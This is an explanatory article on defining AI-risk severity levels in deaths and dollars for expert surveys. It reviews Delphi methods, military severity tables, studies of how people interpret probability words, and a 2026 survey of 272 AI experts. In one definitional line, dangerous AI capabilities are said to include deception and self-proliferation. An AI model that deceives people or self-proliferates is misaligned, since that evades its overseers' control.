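# Defining AI Risk Severity in Dollars, Casualties and Deaths for Expert Surveys

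## What is a severity scale with numbers in it?

A severity scale is a table of ordered levels of harm, for example from "negligible" to "catastrophic", that people use to rate how bad a hazard's consequences would be. Safety engineers have used these scales for decades, and researchers now ask experts on artificial intelligence (AI) to use them to find out which AI risks deserve attention first. Some scales describe their levels only in words, while others tie each level to a number of deaths or casualties, or to a sum of money.

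Suppose two experts both call an AI risk "high impact", but one is thinking of a $50 million loss and the other of 100,000 deaths. A survey will record them as agreeing. If it instead asks whether the harm would exceed 1,000 deaths, the first expert will answer no and the second will answer yes, so their disagreement becomes visible and people can examine it.

The 1,000 deaths in that question are a threshold, the point where one level ends and the next begins. Most scales cover several harm areas, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, each with its own column. An anchor is the number or description that defines a level in one column.

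### Judgment in place of loss records

Insurers can estimate how bad car accidents are from past accidents, but data on many AI risks are scarce and the technology changes quickly. Partly for these reasons, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (the 2026 Delphi study). Estimates for cybercrime can draw on past cases, but misalignment, meaning AI systems' pursuit of goals that nobody intended, has no base rate, or record of how often the harm has followed when it could have.

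Expert elicitation is the structured collection of specialists' judgments about quantities that nobody can measure directly. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, give as examples the chance that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds and the amount that ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100. In one large elicitation, for a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants published in 1990, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. Checking the answers is harder than collecting them, because a panel that puts the chance of a successful attack at 10% may have been right even if the attack succeeds.

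The Delphi method is a form of expert elicitation that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone instead of debating the others face to face. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons, and each expert may revise their own. After the last round, the organisers combine the answers into a group answer, such as the median. Dalkey explained the design in *The Delphi Method* (1969) as a defence against dominant individuals, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform.

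Asking for numbers can expose disagreement that words would hide. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Helmer and Dalkey asked seven experts in an early exercise how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further rounds narrowed them to between 167 and 360. If the organisers had accepted "a large number" as an answer, the hundredfold disagreement in the first round would have looked like agreement, and the experts would have had no reason to reconsider.

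Answers usually converge over the rounds, as Dalkey found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), but a panel can converge on a wrong number. To test accuracy, Dalkey gave university students about 350 almanac-type questions whose answers he knew and they did not. Anonymous feedback made the group estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. Sackman, in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), still judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The almanac results apply to AI risks only by analogy, because nobody yet knows what harms the next five years will bring. Delphi's more modest benefit, giving experts a chance to notice that they have read a definition differently, is better supported here.

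### A severity table at work

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a safety standard for military systems, has a severity scale with numbers in it. Its four categories are as follows.

| Category | Monetary loss | Harm to people | Environmental impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | $10M or more | Death, permanent total disability | Irreversible significant |
| Critical (2) | $1M or more, but less than $10M | Permanent partial disability; injuries or illness that may put at least three personnel in hospital | Reversible significant |
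| Marginal (3) | $100K or more, but less than $1M | Injury or occupational illness resulting in one or more lost work days | Reversible moderate |
| Negligible (4) | Less than $100K | Injury or occupational illness not resulting in a lost work day | Minimal |

A mishap qualifies for a severity category if it meets any one of the criteria in that category's row. A fire that could destroy $12 million of equipment is catastrophic even if nobody would be hurt, and so is a fall that could kill one mechanic without damaging any equipment. The Department of Defense also counts clean-up, the cost of injuries and any known fines towards the financial loss.

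With this table, the two experts from the beginning would again choose the same category, because a $50 million loss and 100,000 deaths both belong in the top one, which has a minimum but no maximum. That is reasonable for people who build vehicles and weapons, since they want to prevent the first death and have little use for a line between a thousand deaths and a million, but it is a poor design for comparing risks to whole societies. A numeric scale separates two opinions only if a threshold lies between them, as on the scale of the 2026 Delphi study, where $50 million falls under "substantial" and 100,000 deaths under "severe".

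The dollar thresholds vary between editions and organisations. The preceding edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D* (2000), classed a loss above $1 million as catastrophic. The 2012 edition raised that threshold to $10 million and kept death in the same category. The Naval Safety Command, which sorts mishaps into classes A to D, puts a fatality in Class A along with property damage of $2.5 million or more. *MIL-STD-882D* presented its dollar values as suggestions for each programme to adjust to the size of its system. It also warned that the manager and the developer would generally have to adapt the categories to reach a "mutual understanding" of the terms, so the numbers alone were evidently not enough.

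The Department of Defense defines risk as a combination of severity and probability. It rates probability on a separate scale from "frequent" down to "improbable", with "eliminated" for hazards that no longer exist, and then combines the two ratings in a matrix. A catastrophic but improbable mishap and a negligible but frequent one both come out as "medium" risks. Someone who hears only "medium" can't tell whether the risk is an unlikely death or frequent bruises, which is a good reason to ask about severity and likelihood separately.

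Severity and likelihood are not fully separate, because a hazard seldom has a single outcome. A fuel leak may stain a hangar floor or kill a crew. To pick one row of the scale, the rater has to decide how unlikely an outcome can be and still count. In 2000, the Department of Defense told raters to judge the "most reasonable credible mishap", which requires them to consider likelihood when they rate severity.

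### Why level 4 is not twice level 2

Survey researchers usually number the levels of a severity scale so that they can calculate with them. The kind of scale determines which calculations they may do, and the usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946).

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. The standard example is the hardness scale for minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral, but the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 3 to 4. An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero point is arbitrary. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Counts are on a ratio scale, so 200 deaths are twice as many as 100.

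Deaths and dollars are therefore ratio quantities, while the levels researchers build from them are ordinal. In the military table, for example, category 4 is the mildest and category 2 the second worst, so the category numbers show only rank. Even where the numbers rise with the harm, the steps can be very uneven. The money thresholds in the 2000 edition were $2,000, $10,000, $200,000 and $1 million, so moving up one category could mean a fivefold or a twentyfold increase.

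The numbers given to severity levels can change which risk looks worse on average. Suppose ten experts rate two risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). For risk A, six choose level 1 and four choose level 5, so the mean is 2.6. For risk B, all ten choose level 3, so B has the higher mean. If the five levels are instead numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, to treat each as ten times as bad as the one below, A averages about 4,000 and B averages 100, even though the experts' answers and the order of the levels are the same.

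Stevens held that means of ordinal ratings are, strictly speaking, improper, and wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he conceded that they often lead to fruitful results. He allowed the median, which stays at the same level under any relabelling that preserves the order. In the example, the median is level 1 for A and level 3 for B whichever labels one uses. But the median is stable because it ignores how far up the scale the four worried experts went, and for a catastrophic risk their answers may be the ones that matter. Not everyone accepts Stevens's classification as a guide to practice. Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that its users never dealt with the early criticisms and overlook later developments in data analysis. Even if one rejects the rule against means, the reversal between A and B remains,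 because a mean depends on an assumption about how much worse each level is than the last.

### Exceedance probability

One way around the problem is to ask for exceedance probabilities instead of a single level. An exceedance probability, P(H > x), is the probability that the harm H over a fixed period is greater than a stated amount x. It cannot increase as x rises, because every outcome that kills more than a million people also kills more than a thousand.

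An expert who spreads 100 percentage points over the levels of a scale also gives the probability of harm at or above each level. If she gives 30 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 25 to substantial, 10 to severe and 5 to catastrophic, she thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, a 15% chance of severe harm or worse and a 40% chance of at least substantial harm. Calculating these probabilities doesn't require deciding whether level 4 is twice as severe as level 2. Saeri and colleagues collected answers in this form and reported both mean severity and the probability of catastrophic harm. Two of their risks had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but catastrophic probabilities of 21.5% and 16.6%. The means alone could not have shown this difference, though it may be noise because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

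The amount x must be interpreted carefully when a level has anchors in several harm areas. Suppose an expert sees a 3% chance that deaths pass the catastrophic threshold and a 4% chance that financial losses do. Passing either threshold counts as catastrophic, so her probability for that level should be between 4%, if deaths pass the threshold only when losses do too, and 7%, if the two never happen together. Readers can't work out the chance of mass death from the final figure.

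### Three jobs for a threshold

In a survey, a threshold fixes what a rating means. Raters must be able to picture the threshold and judge whether a harm falls above or below it, and a rough boundary is often precise enough for that.

A threshold can also define a forecast question so that someone can later resolve it, meaning settle whether the event happened. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong records of accuracy for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045. Scoring such forecasts requires more precision than collecting ratings. The organisers need an observable event and a date, and if the event involves a death toll, they also need a rule about whose count to trust and whether to include deaths from a later famine.

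The last use of a severity scale is to trigger a duty. Some AI laws and company safety policies use deaths or dollars this way, as weapons programmes do. In the Department of Defense's 2000 sample rules, an "occasional" mishap with a loss just above $1 million was a "high" risk, which only a component acquisition executive could accept. If the loss was just below $1 million, the risk was "serious" and a program executive officer could accept it. A loss of exactly $1 million fit neither category, because one began above that sum and the other ended below it. Such a gap would matter little in a survey, but people who want to avoid a duty have good reason to look for one. The 2012 edition closed the gap with the words "equal to or exceeding".

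A threshold designed for one of these purposes may work badly for another. For example, a legislator may choose a sum because a court can establish whether the harm reached it, without implying that harm below it is mild.

For all three jobs, the unit matters as much as the number, and the unit most often misread is "casualties". Casualties include the injured as well as the dead, but people often use the word as a synonym for fatalities, so one rater may read "100 casualties" as 100 deaths and another as mostly injuries. Scales that switch between casualties and deaths from one level to the next are also hard to apply. Saeri and colleagues summarise the physical anchor for "substantial" harm as 1 to 99 casualties and that for "severe" harm as up to 1 million deaths. An accident that injures 500 people and kills nobody fits neither level, because it has too many casualties for "substantial"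 and no deaths to count towards "severe".

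## How differently do people read "likely" and "high impact"?

In March 1951, US intelligence officials wrote in a formal estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

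Kent recalled this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, about thirteen years after the event. It concerns one phrase and one small board, but the people who disagreed had gone over the text together and thought they had settled it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem with a table. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but gave up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would recover exact odds from a phrase. Their second table started from the numbers and had only five steps between impossibility and certainty. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and Kent accepted "likely" as a synonym. Some colleagues laughed at the idea and others attacked it, and he stopped pressing for an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the article that followed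 Kent's, reported general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. "Likely" may therefore be one of the words that people interpret more consistently.

### Official ranges for "likely"

Many organisations have since adopted tables like Kent's. These tables vary greatly and only a few have been tested empirically, according to *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015).

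The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate science, defined "likely" as a probability of 66–90% in its 2001 report (Patt and Schrag, *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, 2003) and as anything above 66% from its 2007 report onward. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which defines it as 55–80%, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). The ranges below for NATO and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) come from *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

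| Scale | Range for "likely" |
|---|---|
| Kent's table | about 63–87% |
| IPCC, 2001 report | 66–90% |
| IPCC, from the 2007 report | 66–100% |
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | 55–80% |
| NATO | 60–90% |
| EFSA | 66–90% |

A 58% chance is "likely" only on the American scale, and a 95% chance is "likely" only on the later IPCC scale. Only chances from 66% to 80% fall within all six ranges. The categories on the later IPCC scale also overlap. "Very likely" means above 90%, which also counts as "likely", so an author who thinks the chance is 95% can truthfully write either.

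Ho and colleagues concluded that intelligence analysts' understanding of probability terms did not match the ranges in official lexicons. They asked a small group of Canadian analysts to interpret terms from ICD 203 and from the lexicon of Britain's Defence Intelligence, then checked the results with a group of British analysts. Wintle and colleagues surveyed 809 members of the public and found a closer match with ICD 203, though "likely" and "unlikely" were among the terms that matched less well.

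### The range beside the word

A table helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered, and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the IPCC meant. One group saw only the probability words, and another also saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time. The other two groups saw a numeric range next to each probability word, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one inside it.

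A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC means more than 90%. Among people who saw no range in the sentence, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When the sentence included the range, those medians fell to 24% and 17%, and the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%. The separate table helped much less. For phrases other than "more likely than not", people with the table gave ranges that fitted the IPCC's definitions 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for people with no guidance.

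Some of the confusion probably came from double negatives. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", as in the claim that it is very unlikely that heat waves will not continue to become more frequent. A reader who lost track of the negatives would answer at the wrong end of the scale. This could inflate the errors, but it cannot easily explain why one format did better than another, since every group read the same sentences.

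*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that found the same result in other countries, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting the range beside the word brought their readings closer to the official ones. Wintle and colleagues report that average agreement in that study was 27% with a link to the table and 40% with the range in brackets. They also cite another experiment by Budescu's group in which the table did not improve agreement, which was 19% with the table and 21% without any numbers.

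Wintle and colleagues then ran a similar comparison with sentences from US intelligence reports. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, had earlier signed up to hear about a research project, so they were probably more interested than the average reader. The main measure was how much a participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

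| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with the link opened the table, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences. Even among them, the overlap was only 44%.

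The bracket format is largely a copying test, since a participant who reads "likely (55–80%)" and repeats the numbers gets a perfect score. That makes it more surprising that almost one best estimate in five fell outside the range printed next to the word. Survey organisers want respondents to copy in this way, because they need them to adopt the definition on the page. An expert survey that defines its levels once, in an introduction, is in much the same position as the linked table. AI experts may look back at the definitions more conscientiously than volunteers do, but training doesn't guarantee that people will apply them consistently. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters who had learned to attach particular numbers to particular phrases still varied as much as other people when the context changed.

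Another remedy is to move the official ranges closer to ordinary usage. Budescu reports that his team derived new cut-off points from how their American sample ordinarily read the terms, then tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of readings fit the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The drawback is that the definitions of extreme terms such as "very unlikely" have to be broad, because people's everyday readings of them are moderate.

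This is a serious drawback for catastrophic risks, where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand can matter a great deal. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies on how people interpret such words, found that people take "rare" to mean 10% on average. A policymaker could not usefully describe a 10% risk of mass death as rare. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may need to be reserved for very narrow intervals at the extremes, such as 0–1%, although a scale with many verbal steps is hard to remember.

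### Worse outcomes, different probabilities

*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) found that the perceived severity of an event affects how people interpret the probability word attached to it. Yet surveys that ask about likelihood and severity separately assume that respondents can answer one question without being swayed by the other.

In one of Patt and Schrag's experiments, participants estimated the probability a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. At first they gave lower numbers for more serious conditions, which is reasonable if those conditions are rarer, because a reader can use the base rate to interpret a vague phrase. After the researchers told participants that the conditions were equally common, the numbers rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening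 conditions.

The base rate is the main difficulty in this research. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, showed that people take many of these words to mean a higher probability when the event is more common. A "slight chance" of rain, for example, means a higher probability in London than in Madrid. An experiment that compares a grave event with a mild one therefore has to use events that are equally common.

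In an experiment, Patt and Schrag gave 152 science students at Boston University a story about either a devastating hurricane or early snow flurries. Half the students played a television forecaster and chose a word for a 10% chance, and they used stronger words for the hurricane. The other half played viewers and chose a probability for an event that was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries. Patt and Schrag infer that forecasters exaggerate serious dangers and that audiences expect this and discount for it. But the students may have thought that hurricanes rarely reach Boston, in which case the viewers' answers have little to do with severity.

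*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a cleaner experiment, which kept the event the same and changed only what was at stake. The event was a rise in sea level, again described as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version the rise would make an island disappear, and in the other high cliffs protected the island. People gave the rise a higher probability when the island was in danger.

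Liefgreen and colleagues' own two studies come closest to an expert risk survey. They recruited 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. Each scenario gave the numerical likelihood of an impact, and the forecaster clicked on one cell of a matrix with four rows for likelihood and four columns for severity. Since the columns already recorded severity, nobody needed to raise the likelihood to show that an event was serious. Yet in the main study, forecasters on average rated severe impacts as more likely than minor ones with the same stated probability. Experience with such matrices made no difference. The researchers' explanation is that leaning high is safer, because understating the chance of a deadly flood does more damage than overstating it.

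The results are less consistent by country. In the pilot study, the effect appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the main study, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia, so the result reversed in both countries that took part in both studies. Liefgreen and colleagues point out that forecasters' own severity ratings rose with their likelihood ratings in all four countries. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the same pattern would appear if a high stated probability made an impact look worse.

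A respondent to an AI risk survey might therefore call a 10% chance of a deadly pandemic "possible" and a 10% chance of a minor data leak "unlikely". If the organisers then multiply likelihood by severity to get a risk score, they partly count severity twice.

Using percentages does not remove these differences in interpretation. Liefgreen and colleagues cite severity effects in how people read percentages and ratios as well as words. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%* (1999), gave people experts' numeric forecasts and found that context still changed how certain the events seemed. In one experiment, as Patt and Schrag recount it, a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Participants described the risk in stronger words if the destination was Calcutta than if it was Honolulu, and later remembered a higher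 number for Calcutta. An organiser who collects "30%" does at least have a fixed record of the number the respondent gave.

Probability words also imply recommendations. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that they convey these recommendations more clearly than they convey probability, while numbers do the reverse. Kent had similarly noticed that a 30% chance of an important event is highly significant, but readers are likely to dismiss the event if an analyst calls it "improbable".

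### What counts as "high impact"?

These experiments tested words for probability, so they do not show how widely people's readings of "major", "catastrophic" or "high impact" differ. They do provide some evidence about vague descriptions of events. In one IPCC sentence from the 2009 experiment, a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean circulation system was "very unlikely". Two readers can disagree about that sentence because they understand "very unlikely" differently, or because they have different ideas of what is large and abrupt. Budescu and colleagues found that participants gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a precise rise in sea level. They caution that the events also differed in other ways, including severity, but still advise authors to define an event as exactly as possible before attaching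 a probability to it.

The Southeast Asian forecasters had to use severity words directly, because the four columns of their matrix were labelled "minimal", "minor", "significant" and "severe". They generally put worse impacts in more severe columns. The separation between impacts varied by country and, in the pilot study, was larger in the Philippines than in Indonesia. The researchers had based the impacts on each country's impact tables, so some of this difference may come from differences in the scenarios rather than in how forecasters understood the words.

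People may disagree more about severity words than about "likely", because probability stops at 100% and harm has no comparable ceiling. Even the members of Kent's board, at 20% and 80%, were only a factor of four apart. But one expert may call a thousand deaths catastrophic while another reserves the word for a billion, a difference of a factor of a million. Researchers can measure the actual spread by asking people to assign deaths or dollars to the words, as Budescu's participants assigned percentages to "likely".

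### Do numbers give false precision?

Many people who know all this still prefer words to numbers. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The IPCC also had practical reasons, since its authors often could not agree on a single probability but could still publish a joint finding using "likely".

The objection is strongest against single figures. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12.5% seems to claim knowledge that nobody has. A range claims less precision, and readers take its width into account. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw the IPCC's wide range for "very likely" thought the authors meant a range of about 23 percentage points, while people who saw a narrower range thought they meant about 11. Words can also suggest more uncertainty than the authors feel. Budescu and colleagues doubt that any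 IPCC author who wrote "very likely" about past temperatures had a probability below 70% in mind, yet a quarter of their participants thought it meant less than 70%.

People who dislike numbers can get used to them. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011, in which analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, especially when asked to use percentages, which could look as if someone had calculated or measured them. According to Barnes, who ran the trial, they got used to the numbers, and the unit paid more attention to its judgments. This is one manager's account of his own unit, so it shows that the practice is workable but not that it improved the forecasts. Numbers also don't reliably make a forecaster more credible. In Collins and Mandel's experiments, they raised credibility when a low-probability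 forecast turned out to be inaccurate, lowered it when such a forecast was accurate, and made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

An organiser who says that "severe" harm begins at 1,000 deaths is defining a level on the severity scale, not estimating how many people AI will kill. Experts who are very unsure can still use exact boundaries like this one, because they can spread their probability over several levels.

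The objection still holds where experts have almost no basis for an answer. Kent thought some estimates were impossible to make, and he wanted to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could judge. His office once had to estimate how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. It added many warnings to the figures and printed a notice in red across the tables saying that nobody should use them without the warnings, in case someone separated the two.

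## How did 272 AI experts rate severity on a numeric scale?

The 2026 Delphi study asked AI specialists to rate the severity of 24 risks on a scale with thresholds in deaths and dollars. The researchers, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, wanted to compare the risks with one another, because most earlier surveys had asked about the overall danger from AI. They also asked who is most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it, but only the severity ratings use the death and dollar thresholds.

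### The panel

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI research lab or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people put themselves forward on a public form. They could track responses only for the database and the nominations, where 826 invitations led to 163 completed surveys, so many of the 272 experts must have come through the networks or the public form. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

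The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of its members were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations, while only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Many of the experts also co-authored the paper. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

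The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into 24 groups. Some groups are very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing an off-the-shelf AI tool.

Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and the average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. This rule screened out some uninformed guesses, but it also meant a different group rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that people may be especially concerned about the risks they specialise in.

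### A hundred points and two scenarios

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The points showed how likely they thought the risk was to cause each level of harm over the next five years (2025–2030), according to the question wording published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study.

The experts answered under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they thought a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would make experts focus on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They acknowledge that, as a result, one expert may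 have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers sent the experts histograms of the panel's answers and anonymous comments, with summaries. They also filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but made keeping an old answer easier than reconsidering it. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

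The researchers averaged the panel's severity distributions without requiring consensus. For the vulnerability and responsibility ratings, they counted a result as consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median, but they considered this test unsuitable for answers spread over several levels. The averages hide a good deal of disagreement, particularly about how many points the catastrophic level deserved.

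### The scale

The experts' scale had ten harm areas. The anchors for physical harm and financial loss were as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Less than $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no loss of life | $10,000 to $1M |
| 3. Substantial | Small-scale casualties (1–99) | $1M to $100M |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties to large-scale loss of life (up to 1 million) | $100M to $10B |
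| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100B to more than $10T |

Property damage had the same dollar thresholds as financial loss. Privacy harm was based on the number of people affected, at least in the middle of the scale. A breach of identifiable data was "minor" if it affected up to 1,000 people and "substantial" if it affected up to a million. The other six areas relied mainly on descriptions. Infrastructure damage ran from a brief local outage to several countries without power, environmental damage from minor and reversible to global ecological collapse, and harm to democratic norms from slight irregularities to authoritarian lock-in. The remaining three areas were toxic or malicious content, differential treatment (discrimination), and human or civil rights.

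The full wording makes the problem with "casualties" worse. An accident that injures 500 people and kills nobody could be "minor", because there is no loss of life, or "severe", because 500 injured people are mass casualties in the usual sense. The researchers probably meant deaths by "1–99 casualties", since the level below excludes any loss of life. At least one expert read it that way and described the substantial level as "1-99 deaths".

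MIT FutureTech notes that if a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were to use the highest severity level that applied. A catastrophic rating could therefore rest on any one of the ten areas, and a 1% chance in each could add up to as much as 10% for the catastrophic level. The published percentages do not show which areas experts had in mind.

In the written comments, one expert expected AI-driven power centralisation to wipe out investors in new AI companies, and chose "severe" because the losses would fall between $100 million and $10 billion. Another, rating disinformation, used the column for democratic norms. A third rated the harm from dangerous AI capabilities as already "severe" because of casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

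### Where the scale came from

Saeri and colleagues adapted their scale from two earlier works, which they described as the best rubric they could find. One was the AI Harm Framework, which Hoffmann and Frase published in 2023 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The other was a set of harm severity scales that Simon Mylius, a co-author of the Delphi study, put on his website in 2024.

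The researchers needed a scale that worked for physical, financial and social harms. It had to be concrete enough to apply consistently, but simple enough for experts who also had to rate the vulnerability of 14 industry sectors and seven types of organisation or person. They settled on five levels and revised the thresholds after a pilot test. The revision they explain in detail is to the financial threshold for a catastrophe.

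### No level for $50 billion

In the pilot version, catastrophic financial loss began at $10 billion. Six experts from AI research, policy and industry completed the whole survey while saying their thoughts aloud, a method called think-aloud testing that helps designers notice where people hesitate or misread a question. They said $10 billion was too low compared with the other levels.

The researchers had two more reasons to raise the threshold to $100 billion. First, some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year; they cite an estimate of the global cost of cybercrime by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti. Second, existing work on global catastrophic risks tends to set the minimum at $100 billion or more.

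The point about existing damage is persuasive, because a well-informed expert should put nearly all 100 points on the top level for any risk that passed the catastrophic threshold before the survey opened. The answer then can't be used to tell a costly nuisance from a disaster.

But the researchers left the upper end of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell between "severe" and the next level. The property column had the same gap. An expert rating the risk of inequality and unemployment asked, "Which category should be selected if we expect financial losses between $10B and $100B?"

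Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that another level would have made the survey more demanding without a proportionate gain in precision. They could have closed the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion instead. The level would then have covered a thousandfold range of financial losses, which is narrower than the ten-thousandfold range it already covered for deaths (about 100 to 1 million).

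An expert's estimate might also easily fall in the gap. Damage of $10 billion a year, the figure that helped to prompt the change, comes to $50 billion if the expert adds up the survey's five years. Anyone who expected such a loss had to round it down to "severe" or up to "catastrophic", and the published ratings do not show which way experts rounded.

Rounding could have affected the headline count of risks at or above 10%. The panel gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm. As a made-up example, suppose that its raters saw, on average, a 5% chance of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, with no worse harm in any other area. If they all rounded those losses up to catastrophic, the chance of harm that really met the catastrophic anchor would be 7.8%, which is below 10%. The 12.8% figure would be right if they all rounded down.

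### What the panel answered

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Catastrophic, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophic, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
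| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

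The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and recalculating the average each time. They estimate how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but not whether such experts as a group are too worried or too relaxed. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so it is uncertain whether this risk belongs among the 18.

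The researchers say that 10% is a convenient reference level for comparing 24 distributions, not an objective threshold, and that small changes in the scale's anchors could move individual risks across it. After the pilot, they had already raised the catastrophic threshold tenfold, from $10 billion to $100 billion. Under the old threshold, losses between those amounts would have counted as catastrophic, and more than 18 risks might have exceeded 10%. Only the six pilot testers used the old threshold, and they were too few to show how large the difference would have been.

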